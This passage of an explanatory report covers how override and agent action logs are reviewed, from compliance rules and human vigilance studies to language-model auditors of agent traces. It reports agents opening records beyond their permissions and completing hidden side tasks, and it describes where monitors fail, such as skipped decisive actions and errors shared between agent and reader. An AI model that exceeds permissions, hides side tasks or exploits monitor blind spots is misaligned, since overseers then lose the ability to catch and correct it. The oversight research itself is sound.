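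PCI DSS is stricter, and it would apply to the shop, which takes card payments. According to SECURITM, a compliance service that reproduces the standard, a business must review all security events at least once a day, along with the logs of systems that handle card data, other critical systems, and systems with security functions, such as firewalls. For the remaining logs, according to WithPCI's *10.4 Audit logs are reviewed to identify anomalies or suspicious activity*, the business sets a review interval through a risk analysis. It must also address any anomalies it finds.

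The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the intent of PCI DSS requirement 10?* (2014) says that stored logs are used in investigations after a breach and daily review is used for detection. Businesses must keep the logs for 12 months, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 10*.

Since 31 March 2025 businesses have had to automate these log reviews. The standard's guidance, reproduced by WithPCI, explains that the amount of data makes manual review difficult even for one or two systems. The standard therefore guarantees only that software will check the logs, and which events are flagged depends on how that software is configured. A tool that flags failed logins and new administrator accounts would miss the shop's override at 22:41 and the new refund limit at 22:58, since both came from authorised accounts. The shop would have reviewed its logs that day without any person learning about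 the new refund limit.

AU-6 leaves more for the organisation to decide. The organisation must review its audit records at an interval it chooses, look for the kinds of unusual activity it has defined, and report findings to the roles it has named. It must also adjust the amount of review when its risks change. An assessor can then hold the organisation to its own choices. This gives a cautious manager a reason to promise little, because a team that reviews its records once a quarter passes if it promised quarterly reviews but fails if it promised weekly ones.

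### How a signed checklist can pass

An assessor can't watch a year of log reading, so they look for evidence of it. In the PCI DSS testing steps that SECURITM reproduces, an assessor checking daily review first verifies that the business's policies define a process, then moves on to observation. For automated review, the assessor examines the mechanism and interviews staff. HHS's *Audit Protocol* (2018) covers policies and procedures that organisations have "adopted and employed". In what seems to be an older protocol, reposted by the compliance vendor HIPAA Secure Now, the test of log review begins with asking management whether a formal or informal policy exists.

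Compliance vendors offer guidance and templates for meeting record-keeping and review requirements. D3Rx's *Information System Activity Review Policy* is a two-page template for HIPAA log review, with a checklist and a review schedule. D3Rx estimates that a customer can adapt it in about ten minutes. For the AI Act's duty to keep logs, Klarvo, another vendor, lists a retention policy and the system's configuration as the evidence needed. This evidence matches the duty, and a company could produce both items without opening a log.

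Suppose the shop adopts such a template. Every Friday the head of its platform team ticks "override log reviewed", signs the sheet and files it. A year later the assessor finds a policy that specifies a reviewer and an interval, 52 signed sheets, and a team head who can describe the procedure. This satisfies the control, so the shop passes. But the sheet has no space to record which entries the team head opened or what they concluded, so they could have signed each one in ten seconds.

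Nobody in this example has to be careless or dishonest. If a control requires a process, signed sheets are reasonable evidence that the process exists. Someone who scrolls through a list of overrides every Friday may sincerely call that a review. It is unclear how often assessors settle for such evidence, and a good one would ask for more. But a test that mainly checks the procedure can't distinguish someone who reads the log carefully from someone who just signs the sheet regularly, so decoupling is easy to miss.

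### What stronger proof would look like

Some official tests already cover more than written policies. HHS has auditors examine a sample of complaint records under HIPAA's Privacy Rule, and a sample of sanctions against staff to check whether the organisation applied its own policy. For general safeguards, however, the documentation can include statements from privacy and security officials. For AU-6, the control on reviewing audit records, NIST's assessment guide lists reports of findings and records of how the organisation responded to them as possible evidence, but assessors choose what to examine from the list, which also includes the policy.

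An assessor of override reviews could start from the log instead of the signed sheets, drawing entries at random and asking who opened each one, when, what that person concluded and what happened next. If an organization had 1,200 overrides in a year and a tenth had no review, a random sample of 30 would include at least one unreviewed entry about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). The organization could still write the missing reviews the night before the assessment. To detect this, the assessor should take the times from a system that the reviewer can't edit, such as the log viewer's record of who opened each entry and when.

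That test shows only that a reviewer reached a verdict. To check whether the verdict was sound, the assessor can judge a few of the same entries independently and compare the results. This would reveal a reviewer who marked the 22:41 override "justified" without mentioning the refund limit.

A team can also plant test entries, such as an override that cites a nonexistent incident number, and count how many the reader reports. The share reported estimates *q*, the chance in the deterrence formula that a reader recognises misuse. If the reader misses all 20 planted entries, the team can be 95% confident that *q* is below about 14% for entries of that kind. The team needs to keep a list of the planted entries so that nobody later mistakes one for a real event.

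Evidence that someone acted on a log entry is harder to fake than a checklist. If the shop narrows an emergency permission and links the change to the log entry that prompted it, the assessor can trace the change back to that entry. A year of reviews without any questions or corrections is a reason to look more closely. Nobody may have read the entries properly, but the overrides may also have been justified, or the expectation of a review may have discouraged misuse.

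### Guidance written for agents

Most of the rules above predate AI agents or cover AI in general. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) collect newer guidance in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes in May. One of its ten principles is auditability, which means authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Under this principle, developers should build the logging and give users a way to inspect the agent's actions. Deployers should protect the logs from tampering and set up monitoring and alerts on them to support incident response. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

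This lets many people read the records without assigning anyone to do so. The principle sets no review interval or minimum coverage. A separate principle on human oversight includes batch review, in which a person examines many actions together, alongside advance approval and live monitoring, but deployers choose the combination that suits them. A deployer could reasonably claim to follow both principles using only approvals and alerts, and nobody would then read the record of a bypass that triggered neither.

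The official documents that Bengio and colleagues quote tend to call for advance approval or logging. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells organisations to define when a person must approve an agent's action, for example before it does something irreversible or when it behaves unusually. In March 2026 advice on the open-source agent OpenClaw, China's national computer emergency centre calls for a "complete operational log audit mechanism". This is closer to review, since an audit involves examining something, but the quote doesn't specify who would do it or how often.

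A coalition of Chinese developers has promised to show users the full chain of an agent's steps and to flag critical operations. Users are unlikely to search a log afterwards, so these notices may be more useful to them than a better archive. The notices still depend on developers correctly deciding which operations are critical.

### What public documents about agents describe

Guidance doesn't reveal what developers build. For *When Agents Act Unwatched*, published in August 2026, Hanjing Shi and Dominic DiFranzo of Lehigh University looked for signs of it in 63 public documents. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other material such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They chose documents with enough detail about how agents run, so the sample doesn't represent agent documentation in general.

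For each document, a coder recorded whether certain functions were clearly visible. A checkpoint had to stop the agent before a consequential action, and a general promise of a "human in the loop" counted as partial unless the document specified the timing and the kind of action. A validator, which checks the agent's work, had to be separate from the part that acted or use meaningfully different evidence. Recovery meant repairing an effect on the outside world, not just retrying a task. Contestability meant that a person could challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy.

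| Function | Clear | Clear or partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (what the agent acts through) | 40 | 55 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 60 | 3 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 46 | 16 |
| Validator independence | 4 | 40 | 22 |
| Recovery | 2 | 40 | 22 |
| Contestability | 1 | 29 | 34 |

In three rows, the last two columns add up to 62 because the coder judged that the function did not apply to one document. The only clear case of contestability came from a general design framework for AI, not from a description of a working agent.

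Shi and DiFranzo argue that observability can be mistaken for accountability. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, they define accountability as answering to a forum that can question, judge and demand a correction. A log can serve as evidence in that process but can't replace it. Because records are already the most visible part of agent systems, a company that adds more of them may seem to have closed an accountability gap, even if nobody has gained the power to stop an action or repair its effects. Users then have to find and prove errors themselves, often too late to intervene.

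In one of Shi and DiFranzo's examples, every edit a coding agent makes is recorded, and a colleague reviews the changes before they are merged. That is soon enough if the merge is the first step that matters, but too late if the agent's tests have already called an outside service or one of its commands has exposed a password. The record may also omit why the agent was allowed to touch a shared file. Shi and DiFranzo don't recommend logging everything, because that can expose workers' and users' private data without helping anyone who wants a mistake corrected.

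The argument is plausible, but the counts support it less strongly than they first appear to. The study covers only what is public, as Shi and DiFranzo stress. A company may have good checkpoints that it never describes, and a research paper about tool use has little reason to explain a complaints procedure. Only one person did the main coding, and the counts depend heavily on where that person drew the line between clear and partial. If both count, traces appear in 60 documents and checkpoints in 46, a much smaller gap than 37 to 6. Contestability still comes last, with 29.

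The coding also had no category for whether anybody reads the traces, so the 37 documents with clear traces may describe some systems whose traces are read daily and some whose traces nobody reads. The closest category is probably escalation, which means handing a problem to a person or another authority, and it was clear in seven documents. A customer who wants to know whether a supplier reviews its agents' bypasses will therefore often have to ask, and would learn more from a few reviewed entries than from the logging policy.

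## Experiments on people: warnings after misuse and approval of dangerous commands

Even a customer who obtains some of a supplier's reviewed entries still has to find out whether a review changes what people do afterwards and how often people notice the problems they should notice. A hospital tested the first question and Anthropic tested something close to the second, but neither experiment used an override log.

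### A warning on the night of the misuse

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes the hospital trial, which ran at a large US academic medical center from January to July 2018. Software monitoring the patient records flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating, without permission. A randomly selected 219 of them received an email the night they were flagged, saying that the center had identified them as having opened a record for no known work-related reason and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no warning. The center disciplined nobody until the trial was over, and later checks confirmed that every flagged access was a real breach.

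| | Emailed that night | Not contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The right-hand column is the best available evidence on what happens when misuse is recorded and nobody responds. The software logged and flagged both groups the same way, so the email was the only planned difference between them. Of the staff who received no email, two in five repeated the misuse, on average 3.6 times each. They were easier to catch than most people recorded in an unread log, because the software had already flagged their entries.

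The trial can't show whether logging discourages a first offence, because all 444 employees in it had already opened a record despite the monitoring. It's also unclear why the email worked. It probably convinced people that somebody was reading the log, as the deterrence condition would predict. But it also told them they had broken a rule, and an employee who had seen no harm in checking a relative's test results might have stopped for that reason alone.

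Nearly all the repeats (96% in the control group) involved the patient whose record the employee had already opened. The center forbids staff to look up relatives, friends and coworkers without written authorisation, so perhaps many of these employees were following the care of one person they knew. The email therefore mostly ended a habit of reopening the same record. A developer who turns off an agent's permission prompts every morning on the same project has a similar habit, and a message about it might well work. Only 13 repeats involved other patients, too few to say much about whether a developer warned about one shortcut would also avoid a different one.

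The dates of the repeats suggest how soon a team has to respond. In the control group, 27% of repeats came within ten days of the first access and only 17% came after 90 days. A warning sent after ten days would have been too late for about a quarter of the repeats, even if it prevented every later one. A warning sent after 90 days, as might happen with a quarterly review, would have been too late for about five-sixths.

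The exact figures warrant caution because the trial covered only one hospital and Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The paper calls the trial nonrandomized but describes random selection, without explaining how the selection worked. Its statistics paragraph describes comparing Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which appears to be left over from a different study. The trial also could not count warned employees who asked a colleague to look at a record for them. The difference between 4 and 90 is too large to attribute to chance, but another hospital might not get a 95% reduction.

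### One dangerous command among many prompts

The hospital used software to notice problems. Anthropic tested how well people notice them, and published the results when it announced that Claude Code's automatic mode would become the default for many customers. In this mode, a second model checks actions in place of the user.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

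Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, and the rest of this table follows from these figures.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

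In this experiment, requiring the tester's approval as well as the check would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check also caught but just 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the ones it missed looked less alarming.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, and *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that 400 reviewers of agents' code approved more of it as they gained experience. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so part of the drop could come from differences between the people tested early and those tested late. People who click through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth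 sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify a change to it. The testers were not risking their own code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully, although Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts in real sessions. More importantly, Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this experiment. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% and been useless, so the 89% means little unless we know how many harmless commands the check would also have stopped.

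Reading a log is also a different task from answering a prompt. The person at the prompt wants to get on with the work, and approving is the quickest way to do that. A log reader is looking for problems, can compare an entry with those around it and can often see what happened next. But the reader may know little about the task and may not see the log until weeks later. The testers' 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a log reader would recognise misuse, and the rate for log readers could be much higher.

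### A warning depends on somebody noticing

Together, the experiments suggest that people respond well to a message about their own conduct but are poor at spotting one bad action in a long series. It would therefore make sense for software to find suspicious entries and for a person to raise them with whoever granted the override.

The benefit of these warnings depends on how much misuse a team notices. Suppose the medical center had relied on readers who recognised half of the improper accesses, and had emailed only those employees. Based on the trial's figures, about 21% of all the staff involved would have done it again, compared with 2% if everyone had got an email. If the readers had been as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the figure would have been about 35%, not much better than the 40% among staff who got no email.

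Misuse was also easy to detect at the medical center, because software can look up whether an employee belongs to a patient's care team. It would be harder to check automatically whether failing card payments justified raising an online shop's refund limit, so people will still have to catch some misuse.

### Rare problems and tired readers

Psychologists have spent decades studying how well people notice rare things, mostly using pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

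*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 results from 29 publications on how people's searches change when targets are rare. People demanded more evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably fall. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

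Judging the stated reason for an override takes more thought than spotting a knife in a picture of a suitcase, but a reader who has found 200 overrides in a row justified will probably still give the next odd one the benefit of the doubt. If so, deterring misuse makes the reader less likely to recognise the misuse that remains. Suppose the reader's chance of recognising misuse fell from 50% to 38%, the same proportional fall as in Wolfe's experiment. The shop would then have to read about 5.5% of entries to discourage a 10-minute shortcut, so its 5% sample would no longer be enough.

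The obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed to remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including a forced delay before answering and showing searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. A second reader helped in one study but not in another.

Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. Students detected more Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T and showed them afterwards where it was. In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted displays contained it. Test entries planted to measure how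 well people read a log may therefore also keep those readers alert, but only to the kinds of misuse that the entries resemble. For example, planting fake incident numbers would do little to help a reader notice an unrelated change to refund limits.

The feedback also has to be selective. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after every image made the low-prevalence effect stronger, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Feedback on planted targets alone makes targets seem more common. Since most log entries are harmless, a reader who gets feedback on every entry could become less watchful than one who gets it only on planted entries.

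Rarity is only part of the explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised 18 actions by a simulated agent. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 such requests (40%), even though these requests were common and the whole study took about 11 minutes. That rate is high, but far lower than that of Anthropic's testers.

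Another group of Yan's participants saw only the ten actions that a model had singled out, including all seven that went too far. They approved 46%, though they should have refused more if rarity were the main difficulty. Some presumably wanted what they approved, since a person may be glad of travel insurance they never requested. But a team that shows its readers fewer entries shouldn't assume that they will judge those more strictly.

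Time on the task also matters, though there is little evidence from tasks close to log reading. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, found only three laboratory tasks that imitate watching a security console. In one, McIntire and colleagues had 20 military and civilian cyber defenders watch for three memorised network addresses and for traffic above a red line, in 40-minute sessions. Their performance began to decline in under 20 minutes. Guidetti and colleagues consider the task too simple to represent real network defence, where analysts may work more than ten hours a day.

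*The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023) describes the same researchers' next simulation, which was harder and spread over three screens. Performance improved over time when the difficulty stayed at its maximum. It declined when the difficulty rose during the session, but that decline could come from the harder work as much as from tiredness. Log readers can avoid much of the problem anyway, because they can leave stored entries and return to them later, which they can't do with a live screen. At five minutes an entry, someone could read three and take a break before the 20 minutes were up.

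### People reading what agents did

Research on how people actually supervise AI systems is only beginning, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). No published experiment seems to have had people read a log of overrides and bypasses. The nearest substitute is three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), each with 12 participants. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and supervised an agent that used a web browser to look things up.

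In the first study, people watched the agent work. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The other two studies come closer to log review, because participants returned to a finished task and judged from the action trail whether the agent's answer was right. In the last study, half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary trail, which listed the agent's steps with screenshots, and 77% with a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published figures imply that the improvement came entirely from people no longer rejecting right answers. With either display, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong ones. They were more confident in those mistakes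 with the new display, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trail.

With so few participants, the percentages are rough, but the participants' explanations may be more useful. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. People reading override logs can easily make the same mistake. "Card payments failing, no reviewer awake" is a good reason, and a reader who is satisfied with it may never check the refund limit.

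*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that confidence was misleading, in a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic tests, and participants knew that those tests covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. A team deciding which reviews to repeat might therefore start with the quick ones and ignore how sure the reviewer felt.

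People may check more carefully after seeing an obvious failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so this is only a hint that a team's careful reading after an incident could fade within days.

Changing how people supervise agents may not help them correct the agents' mistakes. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents on live websites in four ways. According to a summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the method affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them.

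Careful readers with plenty of time also disagree. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people independently examined 1,373 steps from 50 failed agent runs and had to give evidence for every error they marked. Their agreement on which steps were errors scored 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two reviewers can therefore reach different verdicts on the same override without either being careless, and a team that relies on one reader won't find out which entries are hard to judge.

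## Tests of software that reads agent action trails

Careful people disagree about the same trail, and their attention fades as they read, so a team may want software to read first. An automated reader, usually a language model, examines action trails and flags some for people to review. OpenAI runs one on its own coding agents. Researchers have mostly tested such readers on recorded runs where they already knew which agents had misbehaved, so they could count both misses and false alarms.

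### How an automated reader works

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes software that reads agent action trails, from start to finish. The agent's software sends each event to a separate store, where the agent can add entries but can't read or change earlier ones. The entries cover the agent's actions and their results, its written reasoning, and the data it exchanges with outside systems.

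Fixed rules then select actions for closer review. Some rules match a single action, such as any command containing certain text. Others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something outside the company. This matching takes very little computation and filters out most harmless actions. At the online shop, one rule could select every change to a payment setting, and another could select any second release under the same emergency override. Either rule would select the 22:58 release that raised the refund limit.

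A language model examines each selected action. It receives the entries just before the action, a description of the agent's task, the rules that matched and a set of instructions, which can include a team's written policy. The shop's policy might limit an emergency override to changes that the named incident requires. The model returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the entries that support it.

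The software flags a run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. In Zhang and colleagues' design, it then blocks the action, stops the agent and saves the explanation and cited entries as an incident report. The engineer on call could open the report that Saturday night and find the override, both releases, the old and new refund limits, and the policy sentence that the second release seems to break. The software can also run the same steps on a stored trail the next morning, but that is too late to block anything.

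### What the log has to contain

None of this works if the log entries contain too little information. Nian and colleagues define two measures of how much a log holds. Action Coverage Rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log. Record Fidelity measures how complete the entries for those logged actions are. For each one, the team lists the fields needed to reconstruct its effect, calculates what share of them the log contains, and then averages the shares across actions.

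Suppose the shop's release agent took four relevant actions that night, and its log kept the name of each tool and sometimes the result.

| Action | Fields needed | Fields in the log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up failed payments | Tool, query, rows returned | Tool | 1/3 |
| Release the payment fix | Tool, version, result | Tool, result | 2/3 |
| Change the refund limit | Tool, new limit, result | Tool, result | 2/3 |
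| Message the engineer | Tool, recipient, text | Tool | 1/3 |

The Action Coverage Rate is 4/4, or 100%. Record Fidelity, the average of the last column, is 50%. The log records every action but omits the arguments, the details that an agent passes to a tool. A reader can see that the refund limit changed, but not whether it rose to £500 or fell to £5. A log that recorded two of the four actions in full and omitted the other two would score 50% on coverage and 100% on fidelity.

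Average fidelity can be high even when a crucial field is missing. If the shop added every missing field except the new refund limit, Record Fidelity would rise to 11/12, or about 92%, but nobody could judge the one action that needed judging. A team should therefore also check fidelity separately for its riskiest kinds of action. Nian and colleagues leave the thresholds to each deployment and offer no evidence on what they should be.

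Recording a tool call's arguments takes little time. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that some of them built. It intercepts each tool call and stores the full arguments, output and policy decision in a signed log. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model usually takes at least a second to respond, so privacy is a better reason than speed to leave data out of the log.

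### Choosing which actions to audit

Fixed rules alone work poorly for reading action trails. In *StepShield* (2026), a rule-based detector caught 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. A language model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. The drawback is expense, because the model has to read a lot of text and providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word.

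Zhang and colleagues tested whether rules could at least decide when to call the model. They replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Claude Sonnet 5.5 served as the auditor. A model also rewrote the rules and the audit instructions over five rounds, and the researchers kept a revision only if it improved this score:

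detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (audit cost ÷ starting cost)

They then tried three versions on 149 runs, 81 harmful and 68 safe, from tasks that had played no part in the tuning.

| | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules choose, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
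| Rules choose, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but also lowered detection by about nine percentage points. The full audit caught ten harmful runs that were missed with the tuned rules. In five of these, the rules had skipped the decisive action. In two of those five, the log identified a mouse click only by an element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. This is a failure of Record Fidelity. In the other five, the model examined the right actions but judged them too mildly.

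The 72.8% detection rate overstates how well the software reads trails. The auditing model's supplier runs its own safety filter, which sometimes refused to process a trail with harmful content. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection, although a refusal gives a team no explanation to act on. Fourteen of the 59 detections rest only on refusals. Without them, the rate could be as low as 55.6%, though the true figure may be higher because the audit stopped at each refusal.

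The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It comes from four of 68 safe runs, and the same tuned version flagged eight of 33 (24%) in an earlier validation set. The researchers had also dropped every run on which two labelling methods disagreed, which removed the borderline cases that would be hardest for a reader to judge.

In two simulated multi-agent systems, the tuned reader flagged all 20 attacks and none of the 20 harmless runs, using over 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. But the harmless runs contained so little sensitive work that the rules called the model only once. An honest emergency release at the shop would look much more like an attack than those runs.

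### Checking stored trails against new rules

That reader looked for harm in general, but organisations also change their rules. After the refund problem, the shop might forbid any change to payment settings under an emergency override and want to know whether such a change had happened before. Rereading a year of trails for every new rule would be expensive.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper method, in which a writer model reads each trail once and produces a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did and what resulted. The writer isn't given the rules that the trail will later be checked against. A reader model then uses the ledger and one rule to score how suspicious the trail is, from 1 to 10.

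The researchers took 300 trails from each of three benchmarks, SHADE-Arena, tau-bench and tau2-bench. In half of the SHADE-Arena trails, the agent had completed a hidden side task as well as its assigned one. The tau-bench trails come from airline and retail customer service, and the tau2-bench trails from telecom support, where the customer also operates tools. Scripts used the tool results to determine which rules each trail broke, so the correct answers did not depend on a model's judgment.

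The paper measures accuracy as the chance that a reader ranks a random violating trail above a random compliant one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Across eight sets of rules, a model reading ledgers did significantly better than the same model reading full trails on four, with no significant difference on the other four. On SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, the model scored 0.78 with ledgers. On full trails, the same model and one more than twice its size both scored 0.71. With false alarms held to about 10%, the model caught 60% of these violations when reading ledgers and 6% when reading full trails, while the larger model caught 45% from full trails.

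The ledger, a summary, probably works better than the full log partly because it is shorter. Accuracy on these rules fell when the researchers gave the reader both.

Checking one SHADE-Arena trail against eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 by rereading the trail for each rule. The ledger used slightly more tokens than rereading for a single rule, but fewer from the second rule on. When the researchers put ten rules into one request on another set of trails, rereading used about as many tokens as the ledger and was about as accurate. Ledgers therefore suit teams that add rules one at a time, as they tend to after incidents.

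A summary can drop the decisive step, and some did. One ledger merged ten purchases into a single line and lost the amount that a spending rule needed. Similarly, the shop's ledger might accurately record that the agent "restored payments and updated store settings" but omit the £500. On trails of agents operating a computer, the best ledger scored 0.77 against 0.90 for rereading, because the evidence lay in long files and command outputs. Ledgers also did worse on rules about the content of messages. In the telecom trails, they often failed to record whether the customer or the agent had acted, which caused most of the false alarms on one rule.

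A ledger's format affects how much detail it keeps. In a check of 611 actions, ledgers written as chronological prose kept the recipient, amount or file beside the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for ledgers with fixed sections. Adding the agent's state-changing actions to a fixed-section ledger recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost on the computer-use trails, but made the ledger nearly as long as the trail. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original trails and have a person read them before any decision with serious consequences.

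Some rules can be checked without a model-written summary. Where the tau-bench logs recorded each call's arguments, a simple script that listed the calls scored 0.96 on rules about a single action, slightly above the ledger's 0.94. But the script scored close to chance on rules that combined several facts. So a shop with high Record Fidelity could use a script to find every past change to a refund limit, and use the model only to decide whether each change fitted its incident.

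### Evidence that the agent does not write

HarnessAudit, a test framework by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), judges an agent's run using records made by the surrounding software, not the agent's own account. The software logs every tool call, every file or record the agent opens and every message between agents, and it takes a snapshot of the simulated services before and after the run. The agent cannot see the rules for judging the run until it has finished. Fixed checks then decide whether the agent stayed within its permissions, and a language model grades less clear-cut matters, such as whether the agent's steps made sense.

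The researchers ran ten combinations of models and agent software on 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and office work. In all ten, agents broke limits on which records they could open more often than limits on which tools they could use. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, for example, scored 0.82 out of 1 for completing tasks, 0.48 for keeping to permitted tools and 0.21 for keeping to permitted records. Agents tended to choose a sensible tool but use it on the wrong target. A log that holds only tool names would miss the most common kind of violation in this test but could still have an Action Coverage Rate of 100%.

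HarnessAudit measures how agents behave and uses its own verdicts as the correct answers, so it gives no detection rate for the software that reads the trails. Its grading model, GPT-5.4, also graded agents that ran on GPT-5.4, a weakness that the fixed permission checks don't have.

### Readers that share the agent's mistakes

If a model mistakes a harmful step for a harmless one while acting, a second copy may make the same mistake when reading the trail. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that the problem is worst when a model judges work it has just done. When asked in a new conversation to tell working code patches from faulty ones, a model scored 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When it rated its own patch in the response that had produced it, the score fell to 0.89. In another of their tests, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure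 patch. Telling a model that it had written something did not by itself cause the bias. A team can easily remedy the problem by showing the action to the reading model in a separate conversation, as outside material.

That removes only the bias towards its own recent work. Many teams would go further and choose a reader from another developer, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose the agent wrongly accepts a harmful step with probability p₁ and the reader does so with probability p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept it as

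p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Across 15 models, they found an average correlation of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families. If both models err 20% of the time, the first correlation gives a joint miss rate of 9.8% (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16) and the second gives 8.2%. Keeping the reader in the same family but halving its error rate to 10% gives 6.3%. A more accurate reader is worth more here than an unrelated one.

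The measured results are consistent with this. Joint misses were 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families, though they were slightly higher between families when the models' internal activity was read another way. The models were judging fixed true-or-false claims, a simpler task than reading an agent's trail. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors. The second model helped most where its past errors differed most from the first one's. A team can measure this on its own trails by running two candidate readers on cases with known answers and counting the cases both miss.

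Different kinds of log-reading software may complement each other. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared a model judge with a cheap monitor that calls no model. The judge caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases in which the information the agent worked from had become corrupted. The monitor caught every case of corrupted information.

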